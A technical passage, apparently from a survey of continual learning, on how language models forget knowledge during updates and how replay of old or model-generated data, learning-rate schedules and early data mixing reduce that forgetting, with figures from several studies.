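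The table gives the lowest and highest overall figures at each stage, as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to follow requests.

| Training stage | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
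| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| The same, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10% to 20% moderate, and most of the models lost less than 10%. OpenMath2, a model with eight billion weights trained on mathematics problems, lost the most, 28.8%. With the same correction for guessing, the model it was built from answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, so OpenMath2 lost more than half of those correct answers.

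The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Of three reasoning models built from the same Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, the one trained only on code lost 17.7%, while the two trained on broader mixtures lost 12.6% and 8.4%. Larger models usually lost less. In the s1.1 family, which was trained on little data, losses fell from 7.7% at seven billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion.

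Overall figures hide large differences between subjects. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B could no longer correctly answer 5.9% of the questions on science and technology and 25.3% of those on culture. But the culture category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so this is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

### Why these losses are smaller than in earlier studies

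Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier papers and class the forgetting reported in seven of them as high. Many continual learning experiments train a model on one isolated task after another. Harmon and colleagues instead tested finished models that people use, whose training data often mixes many subjects. These models are also a favourable sample, because developers are unlikely to release a version that has visibly lost its general knowledge.

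How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends heavily on the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues tested models specialised in code or mathematics with a plain chat prompt, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which made its answer hard to find. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt contained a few worked examples. When the options in a question were numbers, some reasoning models trained on code replied with the number instead of the option's letter. The researchers used another language model to extract the answers from such replies, which reduced the most extreme losses but left the general pattern unchanged.

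An earlier study with a strict marking rule would have counted these replies as forgotten knowledge. Both marks are useful to a maintainer. The lenient mark is a closer measure of the knowledge retained in the model, and the strict mark shows whether a program that expects a single letter will still work after the update. A recovery test can then show whether the remaining losses are permanent.

Comparing results question by question finds more forgetting than comparing averages, because gains no longer offset losses, so the method does not explain the low figures. Part of the contrast with earlier results comes from the labels. Harmon and colleagues class one earlier result as high forgetting, although it was a drop of only about 10 points on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. On their own scale, a loss of that size is on the border between low and moderate.

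None of these training stages updated a model with recent news. The closest is further pretraining on code, where losses slightly exceeded gains in most of the models. The table is a guide to how much loss competent training can produce, but a maintainer should still test the update in question.

### Testing the memory of names

Perplexity can improve while a model forgets names, because names make up a small part of most texts. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are names. An update lowers the loss by 0.05 on each of the 990 other tokens and raises it by 2 on each name, which cuts the probability the model gives each name to about a seventh of its former value. The total loss changes by −49.5 + 20 = −29.5, so the average loss falls by about 0.03 and perplexity improves.

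Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained GPT-2, a model with about 0.1 billion weights, on 13 billion tokens from one general collection of text and then on 49 billion from another. During the second stage, perplexity on the first collection kept improving, as did the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

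They then tested the model on names of people, places and other things from Wikipedia, choosing names that were relatively common in the first collection and rare in the second. For one measure, M_ex, they gave the model the 32 tokens before a name, had it write the next 32, and calculated the share of outputs that contained the name. For the other, M_in, they gave the model a passage ending with the name and counted how many of the next 32 tokens it wrote matched the original text, position by position.

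Both scores fell sharply when the second stage began and recovered very little. Perplexity on the same passages rose at first but then fell part of the way back. A change of style doesn't explain the decline in the scores, because the two collections were similar in style and the scores also fell in another experiment where the earlier and later text came from the same collection.

The size of the fall is less reliable. Liao and colleagues kept only passages for which the model had produced the right name at the end of the first stage. M_ex therefore started at a perfect score and could only fall, and names that the model began to produce during the second stage could not offset any losses. In a separate experiment without this selection, the model produced the right name in only 0.5% of cases. Even when the researchers trained it on the test passages and tested it immediately, the figure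 was only 1.4%. Results from such a small model are a poor guide to how many names a current one would lose.

M_in also overweights common words. If the original says that a composer was born "in the city of Leipzig" and the model writes "in the city of Vienna", four of the five words match, so the score is 0.8 even though the fact is wrong. M_ex is better for checking facts, provided the maintainer scores all the passages before and after the update and counts gains as well as losses.

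Li and colleagues use a measure that takes less compute and needs no generated text. They compute perplexity on proper nouns only, separately for parts of Wikipedia that changed between two dates and parts that did not. A rise in perplexity on the unchanged parts suggests forgetting, and high perplexity on the changed parts suggests that the model has not learned the new facts.

### Forgetting as lost self-consistency

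All the tests so far depend on a choice of questions or texts. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting without such a choice. A model's own predictions give it no new information, so training on them should leave its predictions unchanged on average. If they change on average, the training procedure has made the model forget something.

To measure this, a researcher has the model generate k training examples, trains a copy on them and records the copy's predictions. After many repetitions from the same starting point, the researcher averages the predictions. The propensity to forget is

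Γₖ = D(q ‖ q*ₖ)

where q is the model's prediction before the training, q*ₖ is the average prediction after it, and D measures the distance between the two, for example as KL divergence.

For example, a learner that starts with no preference between heads and tails, then sees a coin land heads three times and tails once, can estimate the chance of heads as (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If it imagines another toss and learns from it, it will imagine heads with probability 2/3 and raise its estimate to 5/7, or imagine tails with probability 1/3 and lower its estimate to 4/7. Its average estimate is then 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before.

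A second learner remembers only the last toss and gives a probability of 0.9 that the next toss will match it. If the last toss was heads, it gives heads a probability of 0.9. After an imagined toss, the average probability it gives heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The KL divergence between these two next-toss predictions is about 0.025, so this learner forgets.

Sanati and colleagues prove that learners that update exactly by Bayes' rule never forget in this sense, even when their assumptions about the world are wrong. Gradient descent has no such guarantee. In experiments with small neural networks, the researchers found some forgetting even when the kind of data never changed, and forgetting rose sharply when new classes replaced old ones. The networks that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount, so zero forgetting is not always the best target in training.

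By this definition, replacing Rossi with Silva after reading the news is not in itself forgetting. But the measure would take a lot of compute for a large language model, since it requires training many copies. It also gives a single number for the training procedure, while a maintainer deciding on a release needs to know which answers have become wrong.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

A company that uses a vendor's model may have to test updates that it did not make and knows little about. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The most widely reported result, from the first version of the study, was that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions about prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

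All 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". When every number is prime, that switch looks like a collapse in ability, even if neither model can tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On this larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite. This confirmed the objection for the June model. The March model's score is weaker evidence against guessing than it seems, because about two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those composite and everything else prime would also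 score about 84%. This does not prove that the March model used such a shortcut. Chen and colleagues read its working for eight numbers and found the steps mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

The clearest change was in how the model answered. The average reply to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Asking for reasoning raised the March model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June model's. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes capability, which a model acquires in pretraining, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. The study showed a large change in behaviour but did not establish a loss of capability.

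A change in a model's behaviour can damage software that depends on it as much as a drop in accuracy can. Chen and colleagues also measured mismatch, the share of prompts for which the two versions gave different final answers. On another arithmetic task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed. Mismatch requires no answer key, so a company can compute it on its own users' questions and read only the replies that differ.

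Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but complained that nobody could build dependable software on a model that changed every few months without documentation. Customers can at least detect that something has changed by running a fixed set of prompts on every new version.

### Baselines that follow the model down

A maintainer who releases updates regularly needs a rule for when a fall in the score should stop a release. One option is to compare each new score s(t) with the score of a fixed early version. Another is to compare it with a running average of past scores, in which older scores count for less and less:

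b(t) = (1 − λ) b(t − 1) + λ s(t)

The constant λ sets how quickly the baseline follows new scores. At each release, the maintainer subtracts the new score from the previous baseline, b(t − 1), and holds the release back if the difference is at least 3 points.

Suppose the first version scores 90 and every release loses one point. With λ = 0.5, the gaps are:

| Release | New score | Previous baseline | Gap to decayed baseline | Gap to fixed reference |
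|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 90.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 88 | 89.50 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 87 | 88.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 86 | 87.88 | 1.88 | 4 |
| 5 | 85 | 86.94 | 1.94 | 5 |

The fixed reference triggers the alarm at the third release. The decayed baseline never does, because it falls along with the scores. Each gap between the baseline and the new score is half the previous gap plus 1, so it approaches 2 without reaching it, even though the model has lost 20 points after 20 releases.

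If the model loses d points per release, the gap approaches d/λ. With λ = 0.5 and an alarm at 3, a steady loss of up to 1.5 points per release never triggers the alarm. A smaller λ gives older scores more weight in the baseline. At λ = 0.1, a loss of one point per release produces gaps of 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, so the alarm sounds at the fourth release. At λ = 0, the baseline is the same as the fixed reference. These figures are calculated from the formula for scores without noise, not measured on a real model.

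One advantage of the decayed baseline is that it averages out some of the random variation in past scores. If all the scores vary independently by the same amount, the gap between a new score and a single fixed score has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one score, compared with 1.15 times for a decayed baseline with λ = 0.5. The maintainer can get the same benefit by running the fixed version several times and averaging its scores.

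A fixed reference has a different weakness, because some of its questions go out of date. Evaluators can remove those questions and recalculate the old version's score on the rest, which keeps the standard the same, but they need a record of every answer as well as the total. They can also use the decayed baseline alongside it to catch a sudden drop from the recent level. If a model improves by five points over the fixed version and then loses four, it still scores above that version, so the fixed reference alone would miss the loss.

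The record of answers also shows which losses have accumulated. After each release, the maintainer can list the questions that the fixed version answered correctly in several runs and the new version gets wrong. Using every question that any past version got right would make the list too long, because it would include lucky guesses. If each question has four options, a model that only guesses has a 76% chance of getting a given question right at least once in five releases.

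## Mixing old data into the update

Replay mixes text from earlier training into an update, so that the training loss also covers what the model should keep. Similarly, the two-weight model learned both of its items when training alternated between them.

With a fixed amount of computing, each token of old text takes the place of a token of new text. The developer therefore has to decide what share α of the update goes to new data and how to divide the rest among older periods. Suppose an update has B tokens and the data covers t months, including the new one. If all earlier months get equal shares, then

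tokens from the new month = αB

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

With one billion tokens, 41 months of data and α = 1/2, the new month contributes 500 million tokens and each of the 40 earlier months contributes 12.5 million.

### Updating one model 113 times

In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues tested many such divisions on eleven years of web text, using 114 crawls that Common Crawl released between May 2013 and July 2024. They ran over 150 experiments with models of three billion weights. Each run began with 110 billion tokens from the first crawl and then went through the other 113 in order, producing an updated model after each. The shorter runs used 220 billion tokens in total, or just under one billion per update. The longer ones used 440 billion, or about 2.9 billion per update.

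For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, each on equal amounts of text from every crawl up to its date. The last of these, from July 2024, is the reference model for regret, which appears below as excess loss. A figure of 0.072 means a perplexity about 7.5% higher than that model's. The columns for old months and the current month give backward transfer and in-distribution performance. These are the results of the 220-billion-token runs:

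| Share of new data (α) | Excess loss, old months | Excess loss, current month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| 1/t | 0.023 | 0.074 |

Raising replay from zero to 10% of the update helps by far the most. It removes 46% of the excess loss on old months and adds only 0.002 to the loss on the current month. Raising replay from 50% to 90% lowers the loss on old months by just 0.002 and raises it on the current month by 0.024. The standard deviation of the loss across three repeats of the run without replay was below 0.0005, so differences of a few thousandths are probably real.

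When α is set to 1/t, every month so far contributes the same number of tokens to an update. Early months are reused in every later update, so they contribute far more over the whole run. The second crawl contributes 4.3 updates' worth of tokens in total, while the last contributes 0.009, nearly 500 times less. A constant α of 10% does better on both old and current months.

### Matching a model trained from scratch

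In the longer runs, Li and colleagues combined replay with two learning-rate schedules. In the standard schedule, the learning rate rises to the same maximum at the start of every month and then falls along a cosine curve. In the decaying schedule, the maximum also falls from month to month.

| Method | Total tokens (billions) | Excess loss, old months | Excess loss, current month |
|---|---|---|---|
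| No replay | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| No replay, decaying schedule | 440 | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, decaying schedule | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Half replay with the decaying schedule roughly matched the retrained models on old months and beat them on current ones, using 2.6 times less compute. Without replay, doubling the total number of tokens raised the excess loss on old months from 0.072 to 0.082.

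The comparison gives updating two advantages. A retrained model stays in use for up to two years before the next one replaces it, so it does poorly on current months. The updated model had also seen twice as many tokens by July 2024 as the model Li and colleagues trained from scratch for that date. When both had seen 220 billion tokens, half replay with the decaying schedule left an excess loss of 0.025 on old months and 0.055 on current ones, worse than the retrained series on both. Updating saves compute when a developer needs new versions repeatedly. A developer who wants only a July 2024 model and has no older one to build on could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, using half the compute of the long sequence.

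The decaying schedule is also less clearly useful than replay. In the long runs, it lowered the excess loss of half replay by 0.009 on old months but raised it by 0.009 on the current month. In the short runs, it did not lower the excess loss on old months and raised it by 0.013 on the current month.

Without replay, the maximum learning rate mattered a good deal. The best value for the monthly updates was 0.0001, one thirtieth of the maximum in the initial pretraining. Raising it to 0.0003 increased the excess loss to 0.125 on old months and 0.041 on current ones. Lowering it to 0.00005 gave 0.062 and 0.034, so the model forgot less but also learned less.

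Li and colleagues also tried two penalties in place of replay. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, scored 0.061 on old months and 0.032 on current ones in the short runs. Halving the learning rate achieved almost the same result, and EWC took about 30% more computing. Using 10% replay beat EWC on both measures. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's outputs, scored 0.072 and 0.027, the same as training without it. Stronger versions of the LwF penalty made all the results worse. But the researchers chose the strength of both penalties on the first ten months, when the models had forgotten very little, so other settings might have done better over eleven years.

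### Letting old data fade

Equal shares treat a crawl from 2014 like one from last spring. Exponentially decayed replay instead gives older data a share that shrinks by a constant factor per step back in time. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, half of each update goes to the new month. The ten months before it share 25%, the ten before those 12.5%, and so on, with the oldest group taking whatever remains. With 40 earlier months, the update divides as follows:

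| Data | Share of the update | Per month | Per month with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New month | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 10 months back | 25% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 11 to 20 months back | 12.5% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 21 to 30 months back | 6.25% | 0.625% | 1.25% |
| 31 to 40 months back | 6.25% | 0.625% | 1.25% |

At an α of 50%, decayed replay gave an excess loss of 0.037 on old months and 0.038 on current ones. Equal shares at the same α gave 0.024 and 0.042, so decay improved the current month slightly but worsened the old months. Equal shares at a constant α of 70% were better than decay on both, at 0.028 and 0.035. A developer who wants to favour new data therefore does better to reduce the amount of replay than to weight it towards recent months. Decayed replay that made up half of an update protected the old months about as well as equal replay that made up a tenth.

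Decay probably concentrates replay where it is least useful. Last year's web pages resemble this month's, so training on the new crawl already preserves much of what the model learned from them. It does little to preserve what the model learned from the oldest crawls, which decay nearly removes from the mix. At the final update, the 73 months more than 40 steps back together make up about 3% of the tokens, compared with 32% under equal shares.

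The result also depends on the measure, which counts every old month equally. A developer whose users ask mostly about the last two years would weight the months differently and might get a different result. Decayed replay did beat a constant α of 70% on the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, with 0.073 against 0.090 on old versions and 0.041 against 0.055 on current ones. But a constant α of 90% did slightly better than decay, which suggests that the advantage came from using less old text.

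In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2024) had already tried exponential decay on models that match images with captions. They split their largest data set, of 12.7 billion image–text pairs, into seven yearly steps. At each step they replayed as many old pairs as new ones. They either drew equally from each past year or halved the previous replay set and filled the other half from the most recent past year. Under the second method, the replay data in the fourth year is 1/2 from the third year and 1/4 each from the second and first.

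In the larger of *TiC-CLIP*'s two full comparisons on this data, the model found the right match for 52.6% of the test items from earlier years without replay, 60.4% with decayed replay, 60.9% with equal shares, and 62.1% with all the old data. *TiC-CLIP* describes equal shares as consistently better than decay, but in the other three comparisons the two differed by at most 0.1 points on earlier years, and decay was ahead in one. Seven steps are too few for decay to do much harm, because the oldest data still makes up 1/32 of the replay in the seventh year, compared with 1/6 under equal shares.

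The number of steps also explains why the two projects give different advice on α. Garg and colleagues recommend replaying everything when storage allows. With seven years of roughly equal size, the newest year still makes up about a seventh of the training data, but with 114 months, the newest month makes up less than a hundredth. In the seven-year comparison, replaying everything used a quarter of the computing needed to retrain every year, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was 4.7 points lower. Using about 50% more computing closed most of that gap and still took 2.7 times less than retraining every year.

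### Where old data helps and where it hurts

Averages over general web text conceal large differences between subjects. These are the excess losses in the 440-billion-token runs with the standard learning-rate schedule, first for old material and then for current material:

| Test | No replay | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.017 / 0.053 | 0.027 / 0.072 | 0.039 / 0.090 |
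| PyTorch documentation | −0.017 / −0.045 | 0.022 / −0.002 | 0.109 / 0.086 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.049 / 0.030 | 0.000 / −0.008 | −0.025 / −0.026 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.053 / 0.109 | 0.029 / 0.049 | 0.036 / 0.026 |

On Stack Overflow and PyTorch, replay made the models worse even on old material. PyTorch came out in 2016, so earlier crawls contain nothing about it, and replaying them leaves less room for pages that do. For mathematics, the most useful crawls date from before February 2016. NumPy is much older than PyTorch, and models without replay improved on its documentation until about 2016 and then slowly forgot it. The best amount of replay depends on when the useful pages were crawled, so a single α for all subjects cannot suit both libraries. A developer could replay old mathematics and leave out old programming questions. Li and colleagues did not test this, though they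 suggest filtering the replayed text as a next step.

Facts seem to need less protection than the general figures imply. On the proper nouns in unchanged parts of Wikipedia, half replay lowered the excess loss on old material only from 0.025 to 0.017, while the decaying schedule without replay lowered it to 0.010. Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's crawl. Later crawls repeat the same facts, as they did in the updates of Öncel and colleagues. Some of the forgetting on general web text may therefore concern formatting and style.

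On 22 tests of general ability, the final model scored 49.6 without replay and 50.1 with half replay, and the model trained from scratch scored 50.6. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.3, so replay made little or no difference on these tests.

Li and colleagues recommend an α of about one half, or slightly more, to avoid doing badly on any one subject. No method they tried beat retraining on every test. Their models have three billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones, and nearly all their results on ageing are based on perplexity. They also wrote questions with definite answers, but the models got so few right that noise hid the trends. A maintainer can use *TiC-LM* as a guide to the general shape of the trade-off, but should measure factual accuracy separately.

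### Smaller shares for fewer updates

Using old data for half of an update is a lot of replay by the standards of other studies. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) used 5% replay when they moved a model from one English training set to another, and 25% when they moved it from English to German. Each new training set had at least 200 billion tokens. Their recipe, which many later projects have followed, is to raise the learning rate back to about its original maximum, lower it again during the update, and add some replay. Models with 405 million weights then matched, on average, models trained from scratch on both data sets together. A model with ten billion weights also did so for the change between English sets.

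Fine-tuning may need even less old data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that a mixture with as little as 1% pretraining data prevents forgetting when the new data is limited and comes from a narrow field.

These figures conflict less with *TiC-LM* than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues made one or two very large updates, while Li and colleagues made 113 small ones, so small losses could add up. Even in *TiC-LM*, the first 10% of replay gave nearly half of the benefit. How much the new text differs from the old also matters, as the increase from 5% replay for English to 25% for German shows.

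The same difference in set-up probably explains a disagreement about the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the rate back to about its original maximum because a model that has finished pretraining learns slowly at the low rate where it stopped. Li and colleagues found that rates near the original maximum damaged their models, which they suspect is because their updates were smaller and more frequent. For monthly updates, the lower rate is the better starting point.

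Ibrahim and colleagues advise choosing the share of replay by trying several on short runs, since the differences between them show up early in training. They offer no universal value, and the projects they cite as following their work chose quite different ones. One used 60% replay while training on 50 billion tokens of high-quality text, and DeepSeek used 30% when it trained its V2 model on another six trillion tokens to make it better at programming.

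### Measuring how much replay the model needs

A short trial run can set the share of old data at the start, but the need for replay changes as training goes on. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) score old and new examples to choose between them for each place in a training batch. An example's score is the difference between its loss under the current model and its loss under a reference model. The reference for old examples is the original model, and for new examples it is a specialist, a copy that has already trained on the new data without replay.

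Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 2.0 under the current model and 1.7 under the specialist. Its score is 0.3, roughly how much the model still has to learn from it. A mathematics passage had a loss of 1.1 before the update and has 1.5 now, so its score is 0.4, the amount the model has forgotten. If the batch has room for only one of them, the procedure picks the mathematics passage because its score is higher. At every step, the procedure scores twice as many candidates as the batch can hold and keeps the top half.

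At the start, the current model is identical to the original, so every old example scores zero and the batches are almost entirely new text. The share of replayed text rose as the models learned and forgot, reaching 19% to 32% of the batch towards the end. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on legal text, this method left 43% less excess loss on general text than a fixed 10% share of replay did at the same level of learning (0.071 against 0.125). Scores on test tasks fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

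Most of the benefit came from varying the share of old data. When Thede and colleagues picked old examples by their scores but fixed the share at the same average, the results were about as good as with random picks. The method also deliberately protects some kinds of old data more than others. In a German update, it replayed the most vulnerable kinds of web text at up to 2.1 times their proportion of the stored data, and mathematics textbooks at less than their proportion.

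A well-chosen fixed share of old data comes close to the new method, however. On the largest model, with 35 billion weights, a fixed 32% left an excess loss of 0.027 on general text and lowered scores on test tasks by 5 points or less. The new method left an excess loss of 0.024 and did slightly worse on the tasks. It saves developers the search for the right share, but it needs the specialist and an extra pass over the candidates at every step. A smaller model can select the batches, as a model with four billion weights did for the 35-billion-weight model. All these experiments moved models into a new field or language, so they do not show how the method handles years of news.

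One of their results applies to updating an open model without its original training data. Qwen's training data is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead. On legal text, their method left a Qwen model with nine billion weights with an excess loss of 0.031, compared with 0.075 for a fixed 10% replay of the same data. The advantage on test tasks was smaller, probably because Nemotron's data does not cover everything Qwen had learned.

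### Timing the return of old examples

Another approach is to keep the share of old data fixed and schedule when each example is repeated. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) borrowed the rules of SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that schedules flashcards for human learners. As long as the model predicts an example well, the gaps between reviews grow from 1 step to 6, then 15, then 38, with each later gap about 2.5 times the one before. If the model predicts the example badly, the schedule starts again at 1. They applied this to both old and new examples, with old text making up a nominal 20% of each batch.

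They trained on successive versions of Wikipedia pages and asked 500 multiple-choice questions about the old ones. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Before the update | No replay | Random replay | Scheduled replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 54.3 | 11.7 | 25.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 50.2 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 51.6 |

A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, so TinyLlama's score of 11.7% suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer at all. Scheduled replay may therefore have preserved its ability to answer such questions more than its knowledge. For the larger model, scheduled replay beat random replay by 5.4 points. With 500 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Replaying the examples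 that the model currently predicted worst gave TinyLlama only 27.4%, so spacing the replays helped more than simply favouring hard examples.

A training step is a poor unit of time, because some steps change the weights much more than others. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures time by how far the weights have moved. It defines a "day" as the total movement over the first 24 steps of a task, and replays stored examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days, a schedule modelled on human forgetting. If the weights move half as fast after the first day, each later day takes 48 steps, and the first four replays fall at steps 24, 72, 168 and 312. At a constant speed, they would fall at steps 24, 48, 96 and 168.

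Feng and colleagues stored 2% of the data from each earlier task and tested *FOREVER* on three sequences of 5 to 15 language tasks. With a model of 0.6 billion weights, its final accuracy on the 15-task sequence of varied instructions was 42.1%, compared with 34.7% for replay at fixed intervals and 48.2% for training on all tasks at once. But *FOREVER* also penalizes changes to the weights during replay, so timing does not account for the whole gain. An earlier method that spaced replay similarly, but by training steps, reached 41.3%. Across the three sequences, *FOREVER* improved on that method by an average of 1.2 points.

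*FOREVER* follows a theory of human memory, replaying old data often at first and then less and less within each task. *Replay on Demand* starts with almost no replay and increases it according to losses measured on the model itself. For a long update on new text, measured losses are the better guide. *FOREVER*'s short tasks, with 1,000 training examples each, are closer to a series of small fine-tuning jobs than to such an update.

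### Placing the data in pretraining

A developer who pretrains a model can also prepare it for later updates. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports that a model loses less of a skill in later training if material for that skill made up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture than if the material was introduced only after pretraining.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in three stages in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about ten billion tokens of web text, trained them further on texts about music until they stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part or all of the music texts. All the models predicted music texts about equally well after the second stage, so a test straight after that update would have missed the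 effect of early exposure. After the chemistry fine-tuning, the models with more early exposure retained more of their ability to predict music texts.

Some of this effect could come from seeing the music data more often. In a second experiment, every model therefore saw each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or after it. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage, but better after the later training on chemistry. The best split depends on how much further training the developer expects. Models with one billion weights showed a similar pattern. Adding 1% general web text to the music stage helped the smaller models remember even more of the music, but helped the larger ones less.

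Their explanation, which they prove for a simple linear network, is that early exposure gives the skill its own features. If a feature has strength β in the music data and music makes up a share m of pretraining, its strength in the mixture is mβ. The network learns strong features first and never learns those below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and β = 10, music would have to make up at least 2% of the mixture for the network to learn the feature. Chemistry texts do not use this feature, so their gradients do not change it. A model first trained on music after pretraining has to store it by altering features that other subjects share, and the next update can overwrite them.

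*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports the practical advice. After fine-tuning on a specialist field, models whose pretraining had included data from that field had lower loss on both the field and general text. Larger shares of specialist data in pretraining helped more. A small data set can be repeated many times to make up its share. In one of the paper's settings, a 5% share required about 33 passes through the specialist data.

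Early mixing protects what a model already knows but does not prepare it for particular new facts, since next year's news is not available for this year's pretraining. Presenting the older material in chronological order may help the model learn new facts later. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), two models with 110 million weights learned from the same dated records about people. One saw each person's records from 2021 onwards in chronological order, and the other saw them shuffled. In later updates with new facts, the model trained on ordered records needed 16% to 44% fewer training steps and forgot 5% to 57% less about other people.

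## Using text the model generates in place of old data

Replay requires old training text, which many maintainers don't have. Most companies that release a model's weights keep its pretraining data secret. In other cases the data is too large to store, or privacy concerns rule out keeping it. A language model can partly replace the missing data, because pretraining teaches it to produce similar text. Before updating the model, the maintainer can have it generate text to replay in place of the original data.

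### From random patterns to language models

Anthony Robins proposed the idea in 1995 and called it pseudorehearsal. Before training a network on something new, Robins fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. He then trained it on these pairs alongside the new examples, so that it would keep producing the recorded outputs while it learned.

Random inputs are enough for simple binary patterns, but not for images. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Shin, Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate images like the old ones, and had the old classifier label them. In one test, they trained a chain of five classifiers on handwritten digits. The first learned from real images, and each later one learned only from its predecessor's generated images and labels. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. They warn that the method depends heavily on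 the quality of the generated images.

A language model can generate examples of old tasks itself, without a separate generator. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained a small GPT-2 model both to answer questions and to write whole training examples when given a special token. Before each new task, the model generated examples of the earlier ones. After five tasks, a model trained without replay scored 51.5 on average, one trained with generated examples equal to 20% of the new data scored 73.1, and one trained on all five tasks at once scored 76.6.

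Sun and colleagues also noticed that older tasks fade from the generated samples, because the latest version of the model produces them and they reflect the mixture it last trained on. If the generated examples amount to 1% of the new ones, the first task makes up about 1% of the data when the model learns the second. When it learns the third, only about 1% of the generated examples concern the first task, whose share drops to 0.01%. To correct this, they gave each task its own token, which let them generate equal numbers of examples for every earlier task. When generated examples amounted to 5% of the new ones, this raised the average score from 69.6 to 71.5.

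Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, applied the idea to larger models. The original base model sees two examples of an old task and writes more like them. The latest version then rewrites the answers, so that they record what it can do now. Finally, the researchers group the results by similarity and keep typical examples from each group. After Llama-2-7B had learned five tasks in sequence, these were its average scores for overlap with the reference answers:

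| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 19.0 |
| 10% of the real old data, chosen at random | 50.3 |
| Generated data | 52.2 |
| All five tasks at once | 53.1 |

Generated data beat real data partly because the answers came from the model. When Huang and colleagues kept the real questions but replaced the answers with the latest model's own, the results also improved. A real answer can differ from what the model would have written, so training on it changes the model even when the model has forgotten nothing.

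General knowledge was harder to protect. In a test with another model, Alpaca-7B, training on the five tasks lowered its MMLU score from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with rehearsal on generated data. The method also needs a few example questions for anything it is meant to preserve, and nobody can list examples of everything a general-purpose model knows.

### Matching a frozen copy

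Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did without the examples. They freeze a copy of the model before the update, have it generate text without a written prompt, and train the model to minimise

L = L(new) + λ · L(replay)

L(new) is the ordinary training loss on the new text, L(replay) is a loss on the generated text, and λ is the weight on L(replay). By default, each batch of new text came with a replay batch a quarter of its size.

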